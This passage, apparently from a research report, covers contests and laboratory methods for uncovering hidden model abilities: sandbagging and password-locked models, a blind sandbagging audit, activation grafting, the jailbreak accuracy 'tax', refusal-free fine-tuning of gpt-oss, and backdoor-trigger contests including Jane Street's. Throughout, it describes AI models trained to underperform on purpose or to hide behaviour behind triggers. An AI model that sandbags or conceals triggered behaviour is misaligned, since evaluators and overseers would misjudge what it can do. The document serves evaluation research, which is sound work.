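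Who the rivals are also seems to matter. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) covers 16,846 software developers and more than 4.6 million competitive encounters in programming contests. Developers placed by chance among people they had a history of rivalry with did better on average, but the more skilled benefited more and the less skilled did worse. A series of contests with public rankings and returning entrants would therefore probably get more from its strongest people and less from everyone else. That suits an organiser who needs only the best entry, unless the missing idea belongs to a competitor who is weak overall.

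### Problems that firms could not solve themselves

InnoCentive's contests are closer to a search for a hidden ability, because the people who post the problems often don't know whether a solution exists. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms posted there, many after long efforts in their own laboratories. The average prize was about $30,000. Up to 80,000 scientists received the announcements. For a typical problem, about 240 of them read the full statement and ten submitted a solution. The firms accepted solutions to 49 problems, or 29.5%.

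The 29.5% success rate doesn't measure recall, which is the share of soluble problems that the contests solved. Recall would be 29.5% if all 166 problems were soluble, but 59% if only 83 were. The firms also picked the problems and decided what counted as solved, so the success rate might not hold for a different set.

Outsiders to a field did somewhat better than insiders. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far the problem was from their own field of expertise. Among 320 usable replies, each step away from the solver's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, a small effect that was significant only at the 10% level. In one case, toxicologists inside and outside a firm could not explain a pathology in a drug study, but a protein crystallographer solved it with methods common in her own field.

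Some of this advantage may come from how the problems were chosen. Firms that had already tried the obvious approaches may have favoured unusual ones, and scientists who felt wholly unqualified probably never submitted anything. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the benefit of distance reverses at some point. The advantage also doesn't show that ignorance helps, because outsiders usually brought an existing solution from another field. Of the winners, 72.5% said that their solution drew partly or fully on one that they or somebody else had already developed.

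*The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) used the same 166 problems to measure the benefit of diverse solvers that Terwiesch and Xu cite. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of scientific interests among those attracted to a problem raised its chance of being solved by 39%. With that variety held constant, the number of submissions made no significant difference. An organiser looking for a hidden ability in chemistry might therefore gain more from inviting a few dozen chemists, patent examiners and plant engineers than from inviting another thousand people who know the same prompting tricks.

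Winners also reported working longer than losers, an average of 112 hours against 33 in Jeppesen and Lakhani's sample and 74 against 36 in Lakhani and colleagues' slightly larger one. These figures come from people's own recollections, and entrants who could see they were making progress had more reason to continue. Even so, the winners' averages are far above the roughly two hours per entrant that the simplest contest model predicted for a field of 464.

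### How bug bounties slow down

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report security flaws in a company's software. Unlike a tournament it usually has no end date, so its records show what happens to a search over months and years. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, the largest platform for them. Most programmes had a burst of finds in the first weeks and then slowed. Across all 35, the weekly number of finds fell roughly in proportion to

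1/*t*^0.4,

where *t* is the number of weeks since launch. By week 10 the rate is about 40% of its first-week level, and by week 100 about 16%. The decline is steep at first but has a very long tail. On this curve, the first ten weeks supply only a little over a fifth of the finds of the first hundred. A contest that closes after a month may thus catch the easy finds and miss most of what the same crowd would have turned up in two years. The curve describes a typical programme, and some departed from it. Twitter's rate of finds stayed almost constant, and VKontakte, a Russian social network, had its peak months after launch.

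Returns fall faster for individual hunters within one programme. Maillart and colleagues found that the frequency of a hunter's *k*th find in a programme fell as *k*^−1.85, while cumulative rewards rose as *k*^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to *k*^−0.45, so the payoff at the tenth find is about 35% of that at the first. For hunters who spread their work over all programmes, the exponent is +0.19, so the payoff rises slowly. Maillart and colleagues conclude that hunters do well to take what they can see in one programme and move on to the next. They had no data on the hours hunters worked, so the calculation leaves out the time spent searching.

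Hunters who move to new programmes may hurt the ones they leave. In the simplest of Maillart and colleagues' regressions, each new programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing one in the month it opened. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, object that the causation could run the other way, since companies may launch programmes because existing ones are doing well. Using a larger set of public and private programmes and a method meant to deal with this problem, they found no significant effect, though their estimate was still negative and too imprecise to settle the matter. Ng worked at HackerOne, which had a commercial interest in showing that new customers do not harm old ones, but the objection is reasonable. Hunters probably gain by moving to new targets, but it is less certain that older programmes lose by it.

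In both studies, older programmes get fewer finds. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a programme at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, when the median programme received four. A contest on a newly released AI model will therefore probably get more attention than one on last year's model, even if people still use the older one. An organiser who wants an old model searched properly may have to recruit people for it. Maillart and colleagues recommend prioritising newcomers over keeping hunters who have already done well, because each person has a limited number of ideas about one piece of software.

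In bug bounties, a small number of people produce much of the output. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of hackers made nearly 40% of valid submissions. In Maillart and colleagues' data, each tenfold increase in the number of finds in one programme cuts the number of people who reach it by a factor of about 43. InnoCentive's wins were spread more widely, with 87.5% of winners winning only once. This is probably because a bounty hunter can apply one practised method to many websites, whereas each InnoCentive problem called for a different specialist. So a contest that sets many similar targets may depend on whether a few dozen regulars take part, and the total number of entrants is a poor guide to whether they do.

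### What a larger prize buys

Sridhar and Ng also measured how the number of valid reports changes with the size of the bounty, using HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which include more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimate a price elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, meaning that a 10% higher bounty is associated with 1% to 2% more valid reports. Doubling the bounty would bring about 7% to 15% more, or one extra report every two to four months. In the simplest contest model, by comparison, total effort doubles when the prize doubles.

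Sridhar and Ng infer from the low elasticity that hackers work largely for reasons other than money. They may be right, but the elasticity doesn't prove it, because they counted finds rather than hours worked. In the earlier example of a searcher who cares only about money, doubling the prize from $25,000 to $50,000 raised the hours by 58% but the chance of a find by only 19%, because the later hours were less productive. That is an elasticity of about 0.25 for finds, not far above the measured range. Hackers could therefore work much harder for larger bounties and still find few extra bugs.

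The count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one. Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity and think they probably underestimated the response as a result. Managers at HackerOne told them that newcomers care least about price because they want exposure, and that the best hackers care more because they have other offers. If so, a large prize might add few entries but still attract the few people able to find something difficult. None of these studies measured that directly. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti's simulations show large gains from bigger prizes, but their model assumes that effort above a baseline rises in proportion to the prize.

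Contests without cash prizes provide better evidence on motives. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests paid cash, and its executives saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found that extra rivals lowered average scores by about as much in contests without prizes, which suggests that people were competing for rank. Some employers ask for a TopCoder rating, so rank can also be worth money later. In Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti's fitted model, contestants would score 138 points with nothing at all to win, about half the actual average.

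Lakhani and colleagues found that people on InnoCentive were more likely to win if they wanted the prize money, enjoyed hard problems or had free time. Enjoyment was a stronger predictor than wanting the money. People who took part for career or social reasons were less likely to win. Larger prizes were associated with fewer submissions from people who had read the problem, probably because firms offered more for harder problems. One therefore can't judge how hard people searched from the size of the prize.

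Organisers can also encourage effort without offering more money. Sridhar and Ng report that hackers become much more active in a programme once the company starts publishing the flaws they find, presumably because publication gives them credit. Legal protection matters too. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading researchers, nearly a quarter had not reported a flaw for fear of legal trouble, because the company had no policy protecting people who did. Contestants who attack AI models may also fear legal trouble, or losing their accounts, so clear permission in the rules might produce reports that more money would not.

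The work of checking entries can grow faster than the number of entrants. Public programmes on HackerOne engaged 3.5 times as many hackers as invitation-only ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports. Those figures date from before language models could write convincing reports of nonexistent flaws. Open programmes are likely to receive most of these fabricated reports, which strengthens the case for requiring a working demonstration with each entry.

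### Where a hidden ability differs from a bug

A company that receives a bug report can usually reproduce the flaw, pay for it and fix it. After that, nobody can find the flaw again, and someone who reports it second normally earns nothing. Part of the decline in a bounty programme is therefore depletion, though new code adds new flaws. A model's ability is still there after somebody finds it. If entrants share what they learn, one might raise a score from 20 to 40 and the next might build on that method to reach 55, so results in a performance contest could keep improving long after a bounty programme would have slowed. Participants in both would still run out of ideas and move on, but Maillart and colleagues' data don't separate this from depletion, so their curve can't be used to predict how quickly a search for abilities would slow.

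Jailbreak contests are more like bug bounties, since a developer can confirm that a safeguard failed and try to repair it. The repair may block one way of eliciting an ability without removing the ability, so a drop in successful jailbreaks is weak evidence that the model can do less.

Entrants also differ in how sure they can be that there is something to find. A bounty hunter who starts on a large, newly listed website can be nearly certain that it has flaws, and TopCoder's staff try each problem themselves before using it. People asked to look for a hidden ability have no such assurance, and the search model implies that many of them will never start. InnoCentive is the closest comparison here, but its firms could describe the solution they wanted. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard a clearly stated problem with a test for success as essential to buying solutions from outsiders. An organiser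 can provide both when the goal is to get a model above 60 on a particular test, but not when the goal is to find an ability that nobody has thought to test.

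## Laboratory tests of how much ability each kind of access recovers

In an ordinary contest, no one knows what share of a model's hidden abilities the entrants have found. In the laboratory, researchers can hide an ability themselves, so they know how well the model can perform and can measure how much of that performance each method recovers, whether it works through prompts, activations or weights.

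### How a password lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues built each password-locked model from a strong model and a much weaker one. They fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on both models' answers to the same kinds of problem. They paired training prompts that contained the password with the strong model's answers, and all other prompts with the weak model's. Without the password, the finished model does about as badly as the weak one. In the programming version, a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) imitated one with 1 billion.

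Let *L* be the locked model's score without the password, *U* its score with the password, and *E* its score after somebody has tried to elicit the ability without knowing the password. The share recovered is

*R* = (*E* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*).

If a model scores 20 when locked, 80 with the password and 65 after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden points, or 75%. The score with the password also helps to show whether fine-tuning has uncovered an ability or taught a new one. If the fine-tuned model scores well above it, some of the gain is probably new learning.

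### Recovery by fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On tasks that required long answers, repeatedly training the model on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and similar spillover often occurred even when each topic had its own password.

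The quality of the examples mattered more. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below its own score with the password, however many examples it saw. An evaluator looking for an ability that no available person or model can demonstrate would face the same limit. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, because the model makes its own attempts and a checker rewards the correct ones. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers for the checker to reward.

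Entrants in a performance contest that allows retraining would therefore need either good solved examples or a reliable checker. If the organiser has solved examples, publishing a handful might help entrants more than a larger prize would.

These experiments tested only retraining. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor fit for judging jailbreaks and other prompting methods, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist such methods. If prompts could easily bypass a lock, the results would overstate how well prompting recovers hidden abilities.

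### A harder lock

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit breaking to a password lock to try to make the hidden ability harder to recover. A password lock trains only the model's answers, whereas circuit breaking also trains its activations to differ when the password is absent.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results of Hofstätter and colleagues. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed nudge to the model's activations as it runs, failed on both. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended that evaluators use fine-tuning.

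### A blinded audit

The researchers in those experiments knew that each model was hiding something, but the people tested in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did not. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-argument or using many double negatives, so that odd behavior alone would not identify a sandbagging model. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

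In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged a sandbagger called Cedar to be the only model fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model, including the probabilities that model gave each possible next word, so its errors looked like honest errors.

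Much of the blue team's difficulty in identifying sandbagging models came from its prompting tests. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and other text that should not have helped an honest model. Honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and Cedar, a sandbagging model, improved less than one of the honest models. The probes flagged Cedar, but the team didn't trust them because it had seen them react to double negatives.

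For the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained them on one correct worked example from a test and looked for a jump in the score. Cedar's scores jumped, so the team correctly flagged it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one honest model, but became less sure about Oak, the second sandbagger, which it had correctly flagged earlier. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that used software tools, and the team ran out of time before it could train any model on those. The team finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

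Taylor and colleagues later ran the missing test, and training raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the formula gives a recovery of about 270%. Either the training taught Oak something new or the password had not released everything. Honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and most scored almost perfectly at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the example.

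A performance prize would avoid some of these difficulties. The blue team had to decide whether a gain meant sandbagging, and its mistakes were mostly false alarms. An organiser who pays for the highest score doesn't need to know what caused a gain. But contestants limited to prompts would still have struggled to recover much of Cedar's ability, and an organiser who let them retrain the model would need fresh test questions to catch anything like the tic-tac-toe scores.

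Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their red team trained the sandbagging in directly, which may make it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, and that password locks may be easier to undo than other kinds of sandbagging. Both sandbaggers started from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and every test had clear right answers. The audit shows that a competent team with several weeks of combined working time can clear a sandbagging model, but one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

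### Editing activations

Le and colleagues returned in August 2026 to the method that had failed in *The Elicitation Game*. They recorded a model's activations while it answered honestly and while it held back, and took the average difference as a direction, *v*. Steering would add a nudge along *v*. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces whatever the model has along *v* with the honest value *t*:

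*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*,

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and *v* has length 1. The middle term removes the current value, and the last one writes in the honest value. Nudges had probably failed because the lock works like a switch with a threshold. In one model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value had moved about 60% of the way to the honest one, and then rose sharply.

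On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Grafting changed no weights, and two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction. Access to the weights did not guarantee success. Adding random noise to them, a method other researchers had proposed for exposing sandbagging, recovered at most 3%.

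Grafting requires examples of honest behaviour to copy, which Le and colleagues obtained by using the password. When they obtained the examples without it, recovery on a test of hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. A contestant with access to activations would have no password, but might be able to use a few honest answers on a harmless subject instead. An activation direction found from school science questions also recovered answers about hazardous biology, but only when the same kind of training had hidden both.

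Grafting also failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues made. It recovered −11% of the hidden ability, meaning the model did slightly worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The password brought back nearly all of the ability, so the model still had it.

### When prompts do better than retraining

So far, retraining has done at least as well as prompting, but Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found cases where it does much worse in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They study attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When a model underperforms on purpose, groups of heads that normally vary together do so less. The researchers' method retrains only the heads that change most. They compared it with older methods on the locked Mistral models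 from *The Elicitation Game*. The base model has had only pre-training, while the instruct version has also learned to follow instructions.

| Method | What it requires | Base, password lock | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, password lock | Instruct, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | Prompts | 57.8% | 26.8% | 51.4% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | Control of the reply | 57.0% | 60.8% | 50.3% | 25.4% |
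| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 28.2% | 58.4% | 17.8% | 29.4% |
| Retraining selected heads | Weights | 52.3% | 57.1% | 51.6% | 39.2% |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options. On the base model's password lock, five examples in the prompt scored about twice as high as full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken version, where the same five examples scored hardly above guessing.

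Unstable fine-tuning may be part of the explanation. Its result on the base model's password lock varied between runs by about 17 points either way. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues trained on only four examples, and the runs became steadier when they used more. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The 28.2% therefore reflects fine-tuning on very little data, and a laboratory with more would probably do better.

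The table's highest score on the circuit-broken base model, 60.8%, came from writing the opening words of the model's reply. This changes no weights, so a contest that allows only prompts could permit it. An evaluator who tried only worked examples would have reported 26.8% for the same model, and a crowd of entrants with different habits is more likely than one evaluator to try both methods. But many chat products don't let users start the model's reply, so an organiser who runs the contest through an ordinary chat window may unintentionally exclude the best available method.

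On the circuit-broken instruct model, neither input method did much better than guessing, while retraining selected heads reached 39.2%. A prompts-only contest on that model might well have ended with no winner, and the organiser could not have told from the entries that the model could do better.

Results also vary when a model is told to underperform rather than trained to. On MMLU, prompting with five examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Full fine-tuning brought both to between 63% and 69% on average, though results again varied widely between runs. A contest organiser can't assume that a prompting method that worked on last year's model, or on a rival company's, will work on the current one.

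The higher circuit-broken scores, near 60% on multiple-choice questions, may overstate what anybody could get from the model in practice. Le and colleagues tested grafting on the circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*. It seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred, but recovery fell to 35% when they let the model write freely and counted only coherent text. Fine-tuning also worked on Niyigaba and colleagues' circuit-broken base model but failed on the one Le and colleagues made, so circuit-breaking protects hidden abilities much more strongly in some models than in others.

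### What a jailbroken answer leaves out

The locks used in laboratory tests imitate suppression, but much of what post-training hides is behind refusals. The winning entry in a contest to get past refusals is a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model may give a worse answer than it could have given.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the jailbreaks they tested made models less capable even as they got past refusals. They had tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They wrote and collected 313 forbidden requests with checkable answers, and built an automatic grader that gives a refusal zero and any other answer the average of its marks for being specific and convincing. They then compared this grader and several older ones with human ratings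 of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases rated answers 0.48 too high on average, while the new grader was within about 0.01. They attributed part of the overrating to the loss of ability that the jailbreaks caused. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, put figures on the loss. Nobody can easily mark a bomb recipe, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. Some models had an instruction to refuse all mathematics or all biology, and others had fine-tuning to the same effect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on the refusals it already had and reworded school arithmetic to mention bombs or drugs. They then ran eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* its accuracy on the questions that the jailbreak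 got it to answer, the tax is

(*B* − *J*)/*B*.

The highest jailbreak tax, the relative loss of accuracy under a jailbreak, was the 92% that Riegler and colleagues cite for one attack on mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally answers about 94% of grade-school problems correctly, and a 91% relative loss leaves it with about 8%. Anyone who saw only the jailbroken answers would conclude that it could hardly do arithmetic. Other attacks barely lowered accuracy, so training the model to refuse had not destroyed the skill. An attack's success rate at getting answers did not predict how much it lowered accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaking lowered accuracy by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues used a matching set of problems about unicorns and potions as the baseline, to check that the strange wording was not causing the losses.

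They also found that larger models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones. This no longer seems to hold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed the most reasoning. Most of that loss came from the set on planning DNA cloning, where its score fell from 97% to 73%. The average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%. The strongest attack tested reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

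Fifteen of the 28 jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, so these results apply directly to the kind of entry a contest collects. But Zhu and colleagues did more than a typical entrant would. They asked every question in ten ways and, for each jailbreak and set of questions, kept the way that worked best. No single way was best more than about a fifth of the time. A bounty for breaking the safeguard gives entrants no reason to do this extra work.

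The loss was also far larger for longer tasks. In a preliminary test with nine of the jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% of its score on average on open-ended biology tasks that it worked on with tools and helper agents. Zhu and colleagues warn that they had to adapt the jailbreaks for this setting and that a more determined attacker might adapt them better. All their figures are also uncertain because they used harmless questions that the models would have answered anyway and assumed that the loss carries over to harmful ones.

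A model that scores 60 when jailbroken would have scored 65 without the jailbreak if the jailbreak lowers scores by 7.7%, or 100 if it lowers them by 40%. For question-answering with the strongest models of early 2026, a good jailbreak comes close to showing the full ability. For weaker models, and probably for work done by agents, the jailbroken score may be far below what the model can do.

### Refusal-free models and fine-tuning as yardsticks

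A developer can avoid the loss altogether by testing a helpful-only version of the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The company first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

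They then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and computer security, assuming an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars of computing. The biology training combined web browsing practice with specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the human experts. The trained version still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols.

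The biology version did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four internal tests and worse on the rest. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the trained versions did not reach its "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry or in computer security. In biology, a "High" model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

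A contest organiser could use both kinds of training, because they measure different things. The version without refusals shows roughly what the original model would do if it did not refuse. If the ordinary model refuses everything and scores zero on a task, the version without refusals scores 70, and the best jailbreak in the contest scores 56, then the contest has recovered 80% of the ability that refusals were hiding. The heavily trained version shows what a well-funded attacker could train the model to do, including skills it did not have before. Contestants with only prompts should not expect to match that, and neither should contestants with the weights if the prize is $40,000 and the training costs millions.

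Light fine-tuning on a few solved examples, the method that worked on most of the password locks, lies between the two. It is probably the best single measure for a performance contest, because it takes little compute and adds relatively little new skill. But the Mistral results show that it can score 30 points below a plain prompt with worked examples. An organiser would do better to run several methods, including the simple ones, and use the highest score, though even that would be a lower bound on the model's ability.

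### How far artificial locks resemble ordinary post-training

Commercial developers don't normally train passwords into their models, so recovery from a lock may be a poor guide to recovery from real suppression. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to think locks are easier to undo. A lock may amount to a simple rule that depends on one string of text, whereas real suppression could depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the strong behaviour into the model on purpose, so it may be easier to recover than an ability the model picked up in passing. To partly test this, they trained very small models that had the lock from the beginning. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples as for models that acquired the lock later.

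Le and colleagues compared models that underperformed because of an instruction, fine-tuning on a password, or reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers under test conditions. Grafting worked within each group, but the directions that controlled underperformance had almost nothing in common across groups. A direction taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered about 0% of the ability hidden by a password lock. When reinforcement learning had spread the underperformance over a long written answer, grafting failed in three of four runs unless it also damaged the model's fluency. Success on one kind of lock is therefore limited evidence that a method will work on suppression that nobody designed.

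Some hidden capabilities may be easier to find than those in Taylor and colleagues' tests, where the red team chose its methods to fool auditors. Suppression that arises by accident has no such adversary and may be patchier, which would give contestants more chances to notice it. A model that decides for itself to underperform may also reveal this in its written reasoning, though one that hides its reasons would be harder to catch.

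The refusals in gpt-oss came from OpenAI's ordinary safety training rather than an artificial lock, and a moderate amount of further training removed them with little or no loss of general ability. But removing refusals does not necessarily recover suppressed abilities. When Taylor and colleagues trained their two sandbagging models to stop refusing, neither improved on the tests it was failing on purpose. A company could therefore give evaluators a helpful-only model in good faith, and the model might answer every question and still do worse than it could. Contestants trying to beat that model's score would then be competing against a baseline that understated its ability.

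## Contests in which the hidden behaviour was planted

The laboratory tests measured what a few researchers could recover from a model when they knew the right answer. A planted contest gives a similar problem to many contestants, and the organisers can count what they missed. Most planted contests on language models use a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is a behaviour trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sentence or a date. A password lock is a backdoor in which the behaviour is good performance.

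### Forcing an output without finding its trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 ran at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The organisers fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an open model, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each version to produce 100 harmful target strings, such as a command that damages a computer, and planted ten triggers for each target. Entrants received the weights of both the original and altered models, all the targets, and, for practice, the triggers for 20 of them. They then had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets, using at most two days of computing on one high-end processor.

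The organisers gave each entry two scores. The forcing score (officially the "reverse-engineered attack success rate") measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received the entrant's proposed trigger. The recall score compared the proposed triggers with the planted ones. Both used BLEU, a measure of the overlap between two texts that runs from 0 to 1 and comes from machine translation. If *Y* is the set of planted triggers for one target and *X* is the set of guesses, the recall for that target is

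(1/|*Y*|) × Σ max BLEU(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over every planted trigger *y* in *Y*, and the maximum picks the closest guess *x* in *X*. The organisers averaged this over all the targets, and ranked entries by the mean of recall and the forcing score.

If a planted trigger is "The gardener left her gloves on the wall" and an entrant submits a jumble of words and punctuation that makes the model print the target exactly, the forcing score is 1 and the recall is close to 0. The best teams got this result on almost every target. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that their team, which won the track for the smaller model, forced every target in its own tests and scored 97% and 98% on the official leaderboards. No competitor's recall exceeded 17%, and a baseline of random inputs scored 14% to 16%. Maloyan (2026),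 in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports recall of about 17% for the smaller model, against a baseline of 14%.

Straznickas and colleagues say that nobody correctly identified the planted triggers, so recall in the ordinary sense was zero. The recall score of 0.16 is an average of overlaps between texts, and any two English sentences are likely to share a few common words. With a baseline of 0.14, the improvement over chance was (0.16 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14), or about 2% of what was possible, and with a baseline of 0.16 there was no improvement.

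The two scores differ so much because many inputs produce the same output. Entrants used programs that start from some text and repeatedly change it to make the target output more likely. Such a program stops at any input that works, and the organisers planted only ten of those. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting their program at the planted triggers. On the smaller model, it stayed at only about 33% of them and moved from the others to inputs that forced the output more strongly. The organisers had also trained the models to resist the standard search programs, which probably made the planted triggers harder to tell apart from other inputs that work.

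The forcing score showed that entrants could control the model, but it revealed nothing about the model's abilities, because entrants already had the exact text they wanted it to print. The score might still seem the more relevant one for finding a latent capability, since an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a task doesn't mind which prompt works. The recall score matters more when an evaluator wants to know under what conditions a model behaves differently, for example when they suspect that something in the test makes it underperform.

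Averaging the scores hid most of this. An entry with 0.98 for forcing and 0.17 for recall averages about 0.57, which makes the problem look half solved. Random guesses that forced nothing would average about 0.08, so nearly all of the entry's lead over guessing came from forcing. The contest did improve the tools. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force one output from 120 seconds to 17.

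### Jane Street's dormant models

Jane Street, a trading firm, launched a harder puzzle in February 2026. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants could download all the weights. Few could run the large models themselves, so the firm also provided an interface that returned the models' answers and activations. It told entrants that each model had a hidden trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior", but gave no example. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by one of a pair of entrants, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to plant the backdoors.

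Jane Street announced the winners and published a statement on the results on 12 May. Two entrants' write-ups, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, report its contents.

| Model | Planted trigger | Planted behaviour | Entrants who fully found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes the golden ratio in English words | About 15 of roughly 100 |
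| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with full stops and the letter O | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

Among the large models, the crowd found one of the three backdoors. Three backdoors are too few to estimate recall with any confidence. If they were a random sample of similar backdoors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 91%.

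The number of finders also gives an idea of how easily the contest could have missed model 1. If each of 100 entrants had an independent 3% chance of solving it, the contest would miss it about 5% of the time. With 20 such entrants, it would miss it 54% of the time. Real entrants' chances are not equal, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a contest with a few dozen entrants could well have found nothing in any large model.

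One documented solution depended heavily on access to the weights. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how an entrant trained as an astrophysicist spent roughly a month on the large models using only prompts and activations, through a slow interface with a daily quota. On the last day, with no good leads, the entrant subtracted the weights of the original DeepSeek-V3 from those of model 1, then looked up which fragments of text the altered parts responded to most. Fragments such as "O" and ".O" stood out in three neighbouring layers. The entrant gave Google's Gemini lists of these fragments and the model's responses to them, and Gemini produced a strong hypothesis. Soon afterwards, a small grid of dots and Os made model 1 print the next board of the Game of Life.

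The entrant then ran some simple checks, in which model 2 treated the same grid as a drawing and model 1 stopped playing the game when the words "Solve this" came first. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this way of analysing the weights was one of three winning approaches. However, the same entrant had learned little about the warm-up model from it, and it failed on models 2 and 3.

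Prompting's failure isn't surprising. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* puts DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary at about 130,000 tokens, the fragments of text the model reads. That allows about 3.7 × 10²⁵ five-token sequences, whereas Kruger's whole search logged a little over 5,000 answers. People choose prompts more sensibly than a random generator would, but nothing in the model's everyday answers pointed to the Game of Life.

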